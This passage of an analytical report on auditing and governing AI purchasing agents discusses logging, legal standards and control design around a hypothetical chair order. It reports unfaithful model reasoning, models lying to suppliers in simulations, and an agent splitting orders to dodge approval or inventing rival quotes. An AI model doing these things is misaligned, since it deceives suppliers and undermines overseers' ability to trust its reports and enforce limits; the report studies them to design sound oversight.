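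Koch and Wellbrock also describe how a sound purchase can fail an audit. In one of their examples, an agent waits for approval as it should, but the system stores only an approval token, without the approver's identity, the state at the time or a link to the run. Nobody can then establish who approved what. In another, an agent relies on an outdated supplier record and orders from a supplier that isn't approved. A version number for the supplier register would help an auditor find the cause.

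They expect companies that store the whole bundle to resolve disputes more cheaply than companies that log only final outputs, but they leave this for later studies to test. The bundle also covers only actions that change something. The search that removed 35 suppliers changed no record, so it would leave no bundle.

### Recording an interpretation

To audit the agent's interpretation, someone has to compare the manager's words with the way the agent applied them. Luitel similarly wants the provider to keep the original request beside the approved limits, so that investigators can check one against the other. For the word "reliable", the record could look like this:

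| Item | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | The manager's full message | Harness |
| Agent's reading | At least 500 online reviews | Search filter, copied by the harness |
| Effect | 5 of 40 suppliers left, with the names of the other 35 | Harness |
| Rejected alternatives | On-time deliveries to offices; length of warranty | Agent |
| Question to the manager | None | Harness |
| Approval of the reading | None | Harness |

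The harness can copy most of these entries from the run, so the auditor needn't trust the agent's account of them. The rejected alternatives, however, exist only in text that the model writes. If a form requires two, the model may produce two that had no part in its choice. They could still help a manager who reads the form before the search, but they would be weak evidence of how the agent decided. The harness should also store the agent's reading of the instructions before the search begins, because an agent that explains "reliable" after the order can fit the explanation to the supplier it chose.

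Even a complete list of tool calls omits some of what an auditor needs. Cao and colleagues call such logs "semantically lossy" because they show which tools an agent used and the values it passed to them, but not whether its statements matched the data or its actions followed the rules. Their format adds the results the agent received, its conversation with the user and the policy in force. An auditor could use these to detect a false statement by the agent about vetting.

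### Is the agent's written reasoning good evidence?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In the chair run, this reasoning might include the claim that consumer reviews are the best available sign of reliability, which seems to answer the auditor's question directly. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the decision.

A model's written reasoning often omits what influenced its answer. A common test gives a model a hint and checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint when it influences the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in experiments from 2025, reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20 percent of the time. Planted hints are artificial, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found similar problems with ordinary prompts. Some reasoning left out important parts of the decision, and some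 gave a reader no way to predict what the model would do.

Faithfulness also varies between models and tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though that research covered only one type of hint. A company therefore can't assume that a faithfulness rate measured on one model applies to its own agent.

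*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that reasoning became less faithful at the final answer as the model's uncertainty about that answer rose, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. It found no consistent link between faithfulness and correct answers. If this carries over to purchasing, an agent's explanation is likely to be least dependable when two suppliers are nearly equal, and a good choice of supplier doesn't show that the stated reason was the real one.

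Two other studies suggest the same. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question with very similar step-by-step reasoning. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. *TriEx* (2026) studied agents that played poker and explained their moves. Most explanations were faithful before the shared cards appeared, but many more were rationalisations later in the hand. The study judged faithfulness by comparing each explanation with the move and the state of the game, which is less direct than changing a supposed reason and observing the effect.

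In one case, *Project Ariadne* (2026) forced an agent to start its reasoning from a denial of human-caused climate change, and the agent still reached practically the same answer as before. The paper concludes that the written reasoning served as justification after the fact. That conclusion is harsh, given that the agent overrode a false premise, but the case does show that the written steps need not determine the answer.

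An agent's written reasoning is more useful to an auditor as a lead than as proof. If the agent wrote that splitting an order in two would avoid the wait for approval, the company would have a strong reason to investigate. But the absence of such a sentence would not show that the agent split the order for an innocent reason.

A company can sometimes test a stated reason. *Position* (2026) describes a method that changes the factor a model called decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Suppose the agent wrote that it chose a supplier because the supplier could deliver in ten days. The company could repeat the decision in a simulation where that supplier takes 40 days. If the agent still chose that supplier over many repetitions, delivery time was probably not decisive. This test requires the original offers and the same version of the model, which is another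 reason to save the state before each order.

### The cost of keeping and reading records

Lawyers tend to recommend extensive logs. A specialist quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons advises retailers and payment companies to keep the agent's inputs and outputs, the payment instruction, and a timestamped trace of every decision step. As an indication of the volume, agents in Cao and colleagues' simulated shop used an average of about 70,000 to 89,000 tokens per task, depending on the model. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, 70,000 tokens is about 52,000 words, though the count may include text that the model processed more than once.

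Ten thousand logs of that size would take up only about 3 gigabytes, but a person would need more than three hours to read one.

The logs also concentrate confidential information. The chair run's log contains three suppliers' quotes, and a competitor that obtained it could undercut them next time. If the company lets later agents search old logs, one of them might repeat a quote in an email to another supplier. The company can reduce these risks by storing quotes separately, with tighter access, and putting only their hashes in the general log.

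A plain hash of a price is easy to reverse, however. There are only 100,000 possible prices up to €1,000, counting in cents, so a computer can hash them all almost instantly and look for a match. AP2 requires its software to add random data before hashing details that someone might guess, and a company should do the same with bids.

AP2 also limits what each participant sees. The spending limit is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the money. The seller receives a separate document with the conditions on goods. The agent discloses only the conditions relevant to the purchase. This would help keep the chair budget secret from the supplier, unless the supplier processed its own payments and so received both documents.

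Personal data is harder to separate, because the original wording may contain it. If the manager had added that one chair was for a colleague with a back injury, the log would contain health information. An auditor might need the requirement for back support but not the colleague's name. AP2 lists the content of users' prompts among the information to protect, but auditing how the agent interpreted an instruction depends on that content. The company can keep the message in its own restricted records and send suppliers only the structured conditions.

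Retention periods involve a similar conflict. Short ones protect employees and suppliers, but a dispute over the meaning of "reliable" may begin only when the chairs break in their third year. The law may set a minimum for some records. Beyond that, the company could keep the evidence bundle and the interpretation record for as long as a dispute is likely, and delete emails and written reasoning sooner. AP2 sets no retention period for any participant. If the supplier deletes the signed basket after six months and the buyer has kept only its hash, the buyer can no longer prove what was in it.

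No one will ever read many of the logs, and auditors who read only occasional samples will often miss rare faults. If 1 percent of purchases contain a certain fault, an auditor who reads 20 at random has only an 18 percent chance of finding one, and would have to read about 300 for a 95 percent chance. Structured records let auditors search every order instead. A daily query for unapproved orders of the same product from the same supplier would find calls 29 and 30 without anyone opening the log.

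## Do laws judge the outcome, the step or the decision?

The log of the chair run can prove that the agent dropped 35 of 40 suppliers before contacting anyone. Whether this matters legally depends on what the law covers. If it covers only the purchase, there is little to object to, since the company got 60 suitable chairs at €200 each. In disputes over promotions and loans, courts have already had to choose between judging the result and judging the steps before it.

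### A balanced result after a failed exam

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned four Black employees of a state welfare department who had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the job, they first had to pass a written exam, and the department did not consider anyone who failed. All four failed and sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination. They argued that the exam excluded a disproportionate number of Black candidates and had no proven connection with the job.

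About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of those who had passed. It considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, their seniority. The appeals court said the state also ran an affirmative-action programme at this stage, though the state disputed that description.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate / white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
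| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who took the exam | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The last ratio is the product of the other two, so the promotions more than offset the exam's effect. Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. By that standard, the exam put Black candidates at a disadvantage, but the process as a whole did not.

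The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence. The Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote that Title VII forbids employers to classify people in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race, and that promoting 11 other Black candidates did nothing for the four who had failed. The state could still defend the exam, but only by showing that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

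The Court still gave results some weight. It accepted that a balanced workforce can be evidence that an employer did not intend to discriminate. It also noted that the state's focus on the overall result might have had support if the statute's only protection had been a neighbouring clause, which bans discriminatory hiring and firing. The federal agencies that enforce Title VII used the overall result to choose which employers to pursue. They usually took no action if an employer's whole process had no adverse impact, but rejected candidates could still sue.

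Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that, because the four employees had used statistics about a group to prove their case, the state should have been able to answer with statistics about the same group over the whole process. He feared that employers would now abandon tests or adopt quotas. Yellen (1982) proposed a modified version of the state's defence as a compromise in *Bottom Line Defense in Title VII Actions*.

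Powell also pointed out that an employer could get around the ruling by dropping the pass mark and making the exam score one factor in a single overall decision, which would leave no separate barrier to challenge. Congress partly closed off this option in 1991. Plaintiffs must normally identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, but a court may treat the whole process as one practice if they show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

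The 500-review filter works like the exam, since a supplier below the minimum is rejected whatever its other merits. By the majority's reasoning, the company would have to show that consumer reviews predict whether a supplier can deliver 60 chairs to an office, and could not defend the filter by pointing to the good chairs it bought. Powell's loophole exists in software too, because the agent could rank all 40 suppliers without a filter but weight review counts so heavily that the same five come out on top. An auditor looking for unjustified filters would find none, and would have to change the review counts in a simulation to discover how they affect the ranking.

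The analogy does not extend to the law's purpose. Title VII protects workers and job applicants from discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A chair manufacturer is neither a worker nor a job applicant, and a lack of online reviews isn't a protected characteristic. A private company can generally buy from whomever it likes, for any reason.

### When a score is already a decision

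The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, in 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough description of how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

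Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, legislation authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The person is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. The German court hearing OQ's case asked whether these rules applied to the score or only to the lender's refusal.

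The EU court held that the score can itself be a decision. It found the word "decision" broad enough to include the calculation of a person's creditworthiness, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. As for the effect on the person, the German court had found that banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low.

The judges also considered what would happen if they counted only the lender's refusal as a decision:

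| | Would it owe OQ an explanation? | Could it explain the score? |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | No, because it made no "decision" | Yes |
| Lender | Yes, if its refusal was automated | No, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score |

OQ would have had a right to an explanation only from the company that could not give one. The judges called this a gap in legal protection. The limits on automated decisions would also not have applied to the scoring, although it largely determined who got a loan. Under the ruling, a score counts as a decision only where the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

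In the chair purchase, a manager who approves an order from the shortlist of five is in much the same position as the lender. The manager can reject any of the five but can't reinstate a manufacturer that isn't on the list. The filter is even more decisive than OQ's score, because it excludes every supplier with fewer than 500 reviews. By the court's reasoning, the company would have to justify the filter as a decision, even if a person approved the order later.

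The gap in protection could also appear in purchasing. Suppose a catalogue's operator calculates a secret reliability score, and the agent drops every supplier that scores below 70. The operator could tell a rejected supplier that the buying company made the choice, and the company could not explain the score. With the review filter, the company at least knows the criterion, provided the harness recorded it.

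The GDPR protects only natural persons, so a manufacturer that trades as a company has no rights under Article 22. A sole trader has those rights if the agent uses personal data to rate the trader's reliability, but would still have to show that missing one chair order is about as serious as being denied a loan.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the changes would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The law firm Noerr (2026) reported in June that attempts to reconcile the positions of the Commission and the member states had made no decisive progress. The 2023 interpretation applies until legislators agree on new wording.

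### What public buyers owe the suppliers they reject

A public authority has much less freedom than a private company. If a city council's agent used the filter for a large enough contract, the excluded suppliers could challenge it before the council bought anything.

The EU's main procurement directive, 2014/24/EU, covers supply contracts worth at least €140,000 for central government and €216,000 for regional and local authorities. These thresholds have applied since January 2026. An order for 60 office chairs would fall far below them, but a contract to furnish all of a city's schools could exceed them. National rules govern purchases below the thresholds.

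Above the thresholds, authorities must treat suppliers equally. Any minimum requirement must relate to the contract, be proportionate to it and appear in the public notice. The directive also limits the proof of technical ability that an authority may demand. The permitted evidence does not include consumer reviews, but it does include a list of the supplier's main deliveries over the past three years, which would suit a manufacturer that has delivered to offices on time for decades.

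Shortlisting itself is lawful. Under one common procedure, an authority may invite as few as five qualified candidates to bid if it announced objective and non-discriminatory criteria beforehand. A council could therefore reduce 40 suppliers to 5, but not with a criterion its agent invented during the search.

A rejected candidate can ask for the reasons, and the authority has 15 days to answer. The authority must also keep enough documentation to justify its decisions at every stage, for at least three years after the award. If a supplier objects, a review body can suspend the procedure, set aside an unlawful decision or strike out a discriminatory requirement before there is a contract. A decision can sometimes be reviewed even if national law calls it preparatory. In the 2017 case Marina del Mediterráneo, the EU court held that competitors must be able to challenge an authority's decision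 to let a bidder take part, although Spanish law treated it as preparatory.

The directive also bars an authority from splitting a purchase if the effect is to avoid the directive, unless objective reasons justify the split. A similar rule would help with calls 29 and 30, because the company could act on the effect of the split without proving why the agent did it. The agent could still defend the split by showing, for example, that the supplier had only 30 chairs in stock.

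The United Kingdom replaced its EU-derived rules with the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025. Authorities must treat suppliers alike unless a difference between them justifies different treatment, and may set conditions for taking part only if these are a proportionate way to check a supplier's capacity or ability. After assessing the bids, the authority sends each bidder a summary of its assessment. It must then usually wait at least eight working days after publishing the award notice before signing the contract. If a supplier goes to court during this period and notifies the authority, the authority can't sign until the court lifts the suspension or the case ends. Suppliers generally have 30 days to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of a breach.

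Suppliers can use these rights only if they find out about the requirement. The 35 manufacturers in the chair run don't know that an agent considered them, so even a generous right to sue would be useless to them. Public procurement law addresses this by making authorities publish the requirement before they apply it, but private buyers have no such duty.

### Is a purchasing agent high-risk under the EU AI Act?

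For most uses of AI, the EU AI Act requires logs and human oversight only if a system is high-risk. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. The Act lists sensitive uses such as recruiting staff, grading exams and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Buying office furniture is not among them, so the chair agent is almost certainly not high-risk. A larger order would not change this, because the list has no threshold for purchase value.

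A purchasing agent could fall within the list if the company gave it other work. Selecting freelance designers could count as recruitment, since that category includes access to self-employment. Assessing the creditworthiness of suppliers who are sole traders could also fall within the list, but the lookup in call 27 would not if the supplier was a limited company.

The Act makes an exception for some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only do preparatory work for an assessment. The Act is more lenient towards such work than the court was in SCHUFA. But the exception never applies to a system that profiles individuals, so a credit agency could not rely on it for scores like OQ's.

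A high-risk system must automatically record events while it runs, and the organisation using it must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The organisation must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The system's design must let them understand its output, guard against relying on that output too much, override it and stop the system. These duties would help an auditor reconstruct a run, but they do not require a person to approve each step or the agent to state how it read an instruction.

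They are also not yet in force. They were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but an amendment postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as machinery and lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

One duty already applies to ordinary purchasing agents. Since August 2026, developers have had to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A salesperson who reads the emails in calls 18 to 20 should be able to tell that an AI agent wrote them.

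### The AI AGENT Act and the user's expectations

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 5051, would regulate agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. Senator Mark Warner, its only sponsor, introduced it on 21 July 2026, and it remains in the Senate commerce committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the bill would require platforms to admit authorised agents on the same terms as their users. The agents' providers would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could remove them for breaking the rules.

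The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), in the version that Warner circulated in June, would give agents duties towards their users. An agent could not act in a way that is "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". It would have to exercise the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records of its actions, which users could request. Providers could not remove these duties through their terms of service.

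The reference to reasonable expectations would let the FTC examine how an agent interpreted an instruction, even if the agent followed it literally. The FTC's verdict would depend on the purchase. For example, someone who asks for one reliable desk chair for a bedroom might well expect the agent to look for hundreds of good reviews, unlike a company furnishing an office.

The chair company would probably gain nothing from the bill. The June draft covers only consumer-facing platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. A summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) also describes the right to appoint an agent as a right for individuals. An employee's agent might qualify if it bought the chairs through a large retail site, but the draft isn't written for business purchasing.

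Even for consumers, the bill leaves the hardest cases unresolved. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York", and the agent chooses one that costs much more than the user expected. The bill does not specify whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider should bear the loss. It also does not settle when an agent's acts bind its user, so contract law and the existing rules on automated messages would still govern that question.

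The June draft would penalize providers more for patterns of violations by their agents than for individual mistakes. When setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. A provider certified by an approved body would be presumed to comply, but an opponent could rebut that presumption with evidence. The required records could reveal a pattern that no single user would notice, such as the same unexplained filter in thousands of users' logs.

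### Where Singapore and NIST put the checks

Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's tools and data before deployment, then decide when a person must approve its actions. Suitable points include high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, and behaviour that is unusual for the agent. Users could also set their own limits, for example on the value of a purchase.

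For the chairs, this would put checks on the emails and the orders. The filter would run without a check, because a search is reversible, unless the company had configured the harness to treat the loss of 35 out of 40 suppliers as unusual. The framework also warns that people may come to trust an agent too much, and advises companies to test whole tasks and policy compliance as well as individual tool calls.

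The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has focused on identifying agents and establishing what they may do. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In the same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, limit their authority, link their actions to a person's authorisation, and log both actions and intent so that any tampering can be detected. A record of intent could include the agent's interpretation of "reliable", but might not include its real reason for setting the filter.

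The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would give NIST 180 days to identify open protocols for limited and revocable permissions, agents' identities and auditable records of their actions, or to publish model standards where no such protocols exist.

### The unit each instrument uses

| Instrument | Main unit | What it would mean for the 500-review filter |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, as applied in Teal | Step | By analogy, the company must justify the filter even if the final purchase is good |
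| GDPR Article 22, as applied in SCHUFA | Decision | By analogy, the filter is a decision because it largely determines who can win the order |
| EU and UK public procurement law | Decision and record | A public buyer must publish the criterion in advance and keep its reasons |
| EU AI Act | System and record | No duty to log or oversee it, because office purchasing is not high-risk |
| AI AGENT Act (bill) | System, decision and record | A consumer's agent must act within the user's reasonable expectations and record its actions |
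| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Step and system | A person checks it only if the company treats it as high-stakes or unusual |
| NIST's standards work (unfinished) | System and record | A log could link it to an identified agent and a person's authorisation |

A good result is not enough under any of these laws, but none of them requires the private chair company to justify its filter, so the company would have to adopt such a rule itself. Public procurement law is the closest model because it already governs how buyers exclude suppliers.

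## How should checks be divided among the levels?

A private company can choose where to check a purchasing agent. Researchers have proposed governing the path the agent takes, its authority when it acts, or the point at which it commits to a purchase. A company could also judge only the result.

### Rival proposals for what to govern

Kaptein and colleagues argue for checking the path because some violations arise only from a combination of steps. In one of their examples, a bank must keep information about pending deals away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose reply may contain related information. Each agent stays within its permissions, so only someone who can follow both paths would find the breach.

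They treat human approval as one more step in the path, not as a substitute for governing it. An agent may have broken a rule before it asks for approval, or an attacker may have led it there through a series of harmless-looking steps. So the company has to decide when to ask a person and what to show them. Approval would add little if the manager saw only the €6,000 order in call 30, but a screen that also listed call 29 would reveal the split.

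Darapaneni and colleagues focus on the authority an agent holds at the moment it acts:

authority = data access + inference rights + tool rights + action rights

The chair agent has permission to read the supplier register, draw conclusions about suppliers' reliability, use the email tool and place orders. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that AI systems generate millions of outputs a day, most of which nobody relies on, so a company can't govern every output from the moment it is created. They say the action is the moment that matters for accountability. They want control to tighten as a prediction ("this supplier will deliver on time") turns into a recommendation, a decision and finally an order. Software at the tool call then allows the action, denies it or sends it for review. They leave open whether the action is the right moment for every purpose, since a defamatory text, for example,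 can create liability as soon as it exists.

A company can govern an agent's authority more easily than the path the agent takes, because the company can withdraw the right to order and still let the agent search. But a permission to place orders of up to €10,000 allows each half of the split order.

One reason to check the agent before it commits to an order is that orders, unlike searches, are hard to undo. Checking the result rather than the steps allows for good purchases that the agent reaches in ways nobody foresaw.

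These proposals mostly answer different questions:

| What to govern | Question | Answer for the chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What may this agent do at all? | Contact suppliers and order goods, but not pay invoices |
| Path | Is the next action acceptable after the earlier ones? | A second €6,000 order is not |
| Commitment | When does someone have to decide? | Before the first order reaches the supplier |
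| Result | Did the company get what it needed? | Yes, if 60 people have usable chairs on time |

A company can combine checks at different levels. Luo and Leon-Garcia, who put human review at the commitment, also propose a "behavioral envelope", a specification written before the system runs. It lists the system's agents, tools, data sources and points of human review, and limits how they may interact. Software outside the agents enforces the specification on intermediate steps as well as final actions.

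The proposals conflict when a purchase passes one check and fails another. If the agent vets the supplier only after ordering and the chairs turn out well, the purchase passes a check of the final order but fails a check of the tool calls. The company has to decide in advance whether vetting a supplier before ordering matters even when nothing goes wrong. The same manager also has to divide their time among the checks.

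The filter of 500 reviews could pass all of them. The agent has authority to search, no existing path rule forbids the filter, the search does not commit the company to anything, and the chairs may be fine.

### Controlling behaviour or results

Managers faced this choice with human buyers long before AI agents existed. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) describes a company whose purchasing department of 22 employees bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, while its warehouses employed about 1,400 people.

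Each buyer asked three or four manufacturers for a price, considered what he or she knew of their honesty and past performance, and chose one. The supervisor could check that choice mainly by its cost, without following the buyer's steps, because competition had already established a fair price. Warehouse foremen, by contrast, had to watch people work. Ouchi concludes that prices are a far more efficient means of control than rules.

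The staff numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion, since storing and packing goods takes more people than ordering them. Managers also made up a slightly larger share of the purchasing staff (3 of 22) than of the warehouse staff (about 150 of 1,400). The argument depends on competition among suppliers. Ouchi notes that when only one or two manufacturers can make a part, the company has to examine the contract and the buyer more closely. Even this department had one absolute rule about behaviour, which forbade buyers from accepting gifts from suppliers.

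The chair company also collects three quotes, but the agent chose which suppliers could compete. If its filter removed the cheapest manufacturer, the lowest of the three quotes would still be too high. A price check therefore depends on how the agent filtered the suppliers.

Ouchi generalises the choice with two conditions, each with an example:

| | The company knows which steps lead to a good result | It does not |
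|---|---|---|
| It can measure the result | Control either (the Apollo moon landings) | Control results (a fashion boutique) |
| It cannot | Control behaviour (a tin can factory) | Select and train people who share its values (a research laboratory) |

The quantity and price of the chairs are easy to measure. Vetting suppliers suits control of behaviour, because the company knows which records to look up and a fraudulent supplier may deliver normally for months. Reliability is closer to the laboratory's position, because buyers disagree about the right test and the result may take years to appear. For an agent, selecting the right people would mean choosing a model that has shown good judgement in tests. This offers less assurance than selecting an employee, because a new version of the model may behave differently.

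Even where a company can measure results perfectly, the size of the possible loss can justify checking the steps. The Apollo programme could have judged each mission by whether the capsule returned, but it had hundreds of controllers monitor every step because one failure would have been too great a loss.

Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, combined Ouchi's account with economic theory and tested four predictions on 54 shops in a Californian shopping centre. She counted a salary as control of behaviour and a commission on sales as control of results. She expected salaries to be more common where:

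- the sales job was more routine
- managers could observe staff more easily
- commissions were more expensive to administer
- the business was riskier

All four predictions held, though the evidence for the last was weak. The most important factor was how routine the job was. Together, the four factors correctly classified 45 of the 54 shops, whereas guessing "salary" every time would have been right for 33. That comparison somewhat overstates how well the theory predicts, because Eisenhardt fitted the classification to the same shops. A survey of existing pay schemes also can't show which scheme worked better.

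Risk matters in her theory because a salesperson on commission can lose income through bad luck and usually wants compensation for that. If workers don't mind risk, the choice between judging behaviour and judging results depends only on which is cheaper to measure. A purchasing agent earns no wage, so it needs no such compensation, and this removes one argument against judging it by results. But the company still bears the loss when an order goes wrong.

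Darapaneni and colleagues describe delegation to an AI agent as a problem "without divergent interests". In their view, losses come from incomplete instructions and from what the company can't see, so it should rely on well-placed approvals and narrow authority instead of incentives. But models in vending simulations have lied to suppliers, which shows that an agent without self-interest may still not share the company's aims.

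### When measured results displace other work

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) offers an explanation of why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Most jobs involve several tasks. If a bonus rewards only the measurable ones, workers have a reason to neglect the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on whatever the tests don't cover.

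The result holds only if the tasks compete for effort. A bonus for low prices would discourage careful vetting if vetting only took time away from bargaining, but would encourage it if vetting also led the buyer to cheaper suppliers.

Incentives affect a purchasing agent even though nobody pays it a bonus, because developers reward models during training and companies choose between them by their scores. A company that selected its agent by savings alone could end up with one that saves money by inventing rival offers. It could avoid this by including honesty and vetting in the selection test. If it can't measure them well, it could give savings less weight or restrict what the agent may do.

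### Regulating the plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three stages at which a government can intervene in a firm's work. The government can prescribe the firm's technology or actions, set standards for its output, or require it to plan. For the chairs, the agent decides what "reliable" means at the planning stage.

Their food safety example shows why a regulator might prefer planning. American inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell ("poke and sniff"), which is poor at detecting microbes. Since 1996, regulations have required meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at every stage of production. Each firm then finds its "critical control points", where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. It sets a limit for each point, monitors it, corrects any deviation and keeps records. Inspectors can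 examine the firm's plan and take their own samples, but the plan does not need prior approval.

Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulating how firms plan can work well when firms differ from one another and their output is hard to monitor. This approach leaves decisions to the people who know most about the risks, but regulators must judge what counts as good management, which is often ambiguous.

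Both conditions apply to much of a company's purchasing. No single definition of reliability suits chairs, servers and cleaning services, and a supplier's reliability is hard to observe when the agent places an order. The company could therefore make the supplier filter a critical control point. It might require the agent to stop whenever a filter removes more than half the suppliers, and to show the manager the criterion and the number of suppliers left. This rule would have stopped the chair search, which removed 35 of 40 suppliers. For standard printer paper, which is easy to compare and inspect, a limit on the price per box would be simpler.

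A poor plan can satisfy such a rule. An agent might first search only for suppliers with many reviews, find 6 and keep 5. The company would therefore also have to set a minimum length for the first list or check how the agent compiled it.

### Placing each rule

Koch and Wellbrock sort individual rules, whereas these theories compare whole methods of control. Koch and Wellbrock set three conditions for a check before the act (observable, decidable and timely). They add attestability, which a later audit depends on and which means that logs, signatures or other evidence can establish what happened. If the harness can't observe an event and nobody could reconstruct it afterwards, the company has to deal with the risk when it designs the system, for instance by withholding access.

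Koch and Wellbrock apply the test to an invented procurement agent that can look up approved catalogues, compare quotes and draft orders. They would enforce the list of approved suppliers and the approval threshold before the agent acts, although the threshold also needs evidence for a later audit. They would build limits on the agent's access partly into its design. They would have people judge whether it ranks suppliers fairly, with support from periodic audits.

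They also describe a check that is too broad, a rule that blocks every supplier outside the catalogue. The rule makes the company appear safer, but it also blocks a legitimate emergency purchase that should have gone through an exception process.

For the chair company, the test would give roughly these results:

| Requirement | Result of the test | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval above €10,000 | Observable, decidable and timely if the harness adds up related orders | Before the first order |
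| Three quotes | Observable, decidable and timely | Before the first order |
| Vetting of a new supplier | The existence of a record is decidable, its quality less so | Before the first order, with a later audit of some records |
| No disclosure of the budget | Observable and timely, mostly decidable | Before each email, or in the design by withholding the figure |
| No false claims to suppliers | Decidable only when the company can check the claim | Before the email for claims about quotes, otherwise in an audit |
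| "Decent" and "reliable" | Not decidable as written | A manager approves the agent's reading before the search |
| No preference for the top of a list | Not observable in one run | Shuffled lists, and a comparison of many runs |
| 60 undamaged chairs | Not observable when the agent orders | On delivery, before payment |

A company can change these answers. If the manager defines "reliable" as three years of on-time deliveries to offices, the harness can look for that record, and a person no longer has to judge reliability. But the definition might exclude a capable manufacturer that is two years old.

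The test requires yes-or-no answers to questions of degree, such as whether a model can recognise a disclosed budget well enough. Koch and Wellbrock acknowledge that different people may assign the same rule to different levels, and call for studies of how often they agree. The test also doesn't account for how much harm a violation would do. A rule against ordering the wrong shade of grey might be observable, decidable and timely, but hardly worth a manager's attention.

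### When is a check worth its cost?

A simple calculation can supply the missing costs. Let:

- *p* be the probability that an action is faulty
- *d* be the probability that the check catches a faulty action
- *L* be the loss that catching the fault would prevent
- *c* be the cost of one check
- *f* be the probability that the check flags a sound action
- *D* be the cost of a false alarm, including any delay

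Without the check, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the company still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from the faults it misses, and pays for the check and the false alarms. The check is therefore worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*

Suppose 2 percent of orders are faulty, a manager's review catches 90 percent of them, and each fault caught saves €3,000. Each review costs €8 and wrongly stops 5 percent of sound orders, and each wrongful stop costs €100. The expected benefit per order is 0.02 × 0.9 × €3,000 = €54. The expected cost per order is €8 + 0.98 × 0.05 × €100, or about €13.

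Searches give different answers depending on what they decide:

| Action | *p* | *d* | *L* | *c* | *f* | *D* | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 2% | 0.9 | €3,000 | €8 | 5% | €100 | €54.00 | €12.90 |
| Ordinary catalogue search | 2% | 0.9 | €20 | €2 | 5% | €10 | €0.36 | €2.49 |
| Search that sets the supplier filter | 20% | 0.5 | €600 | €4 | 5% | €10 | €60.00 | €4.40 |

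A mistake in an ordinary search usually costs little more than repeating the search, so human review isn't worthwhile. An automatic check that costs 2 cents, with false alarms costing €1, still would be. The last row assumes that a bad filter is much more common and raises the price by €10 a chair. Even if only 2 percent of filters were bad, the benefit of €6 would exceed the cost of about €4.50, so it would be a mistake for a company to treat all searches as harmless.

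The company can measure *c* by timing its reviewers and *f* by giving them orders it knows to be sound. To measure *d*, it has to plant faults. The value of *d* can change whether a review is worthwhile. In Anthropic's test of coding approvals, people caught only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewing the order would bring about €8 of benefit, less than the review would cost.

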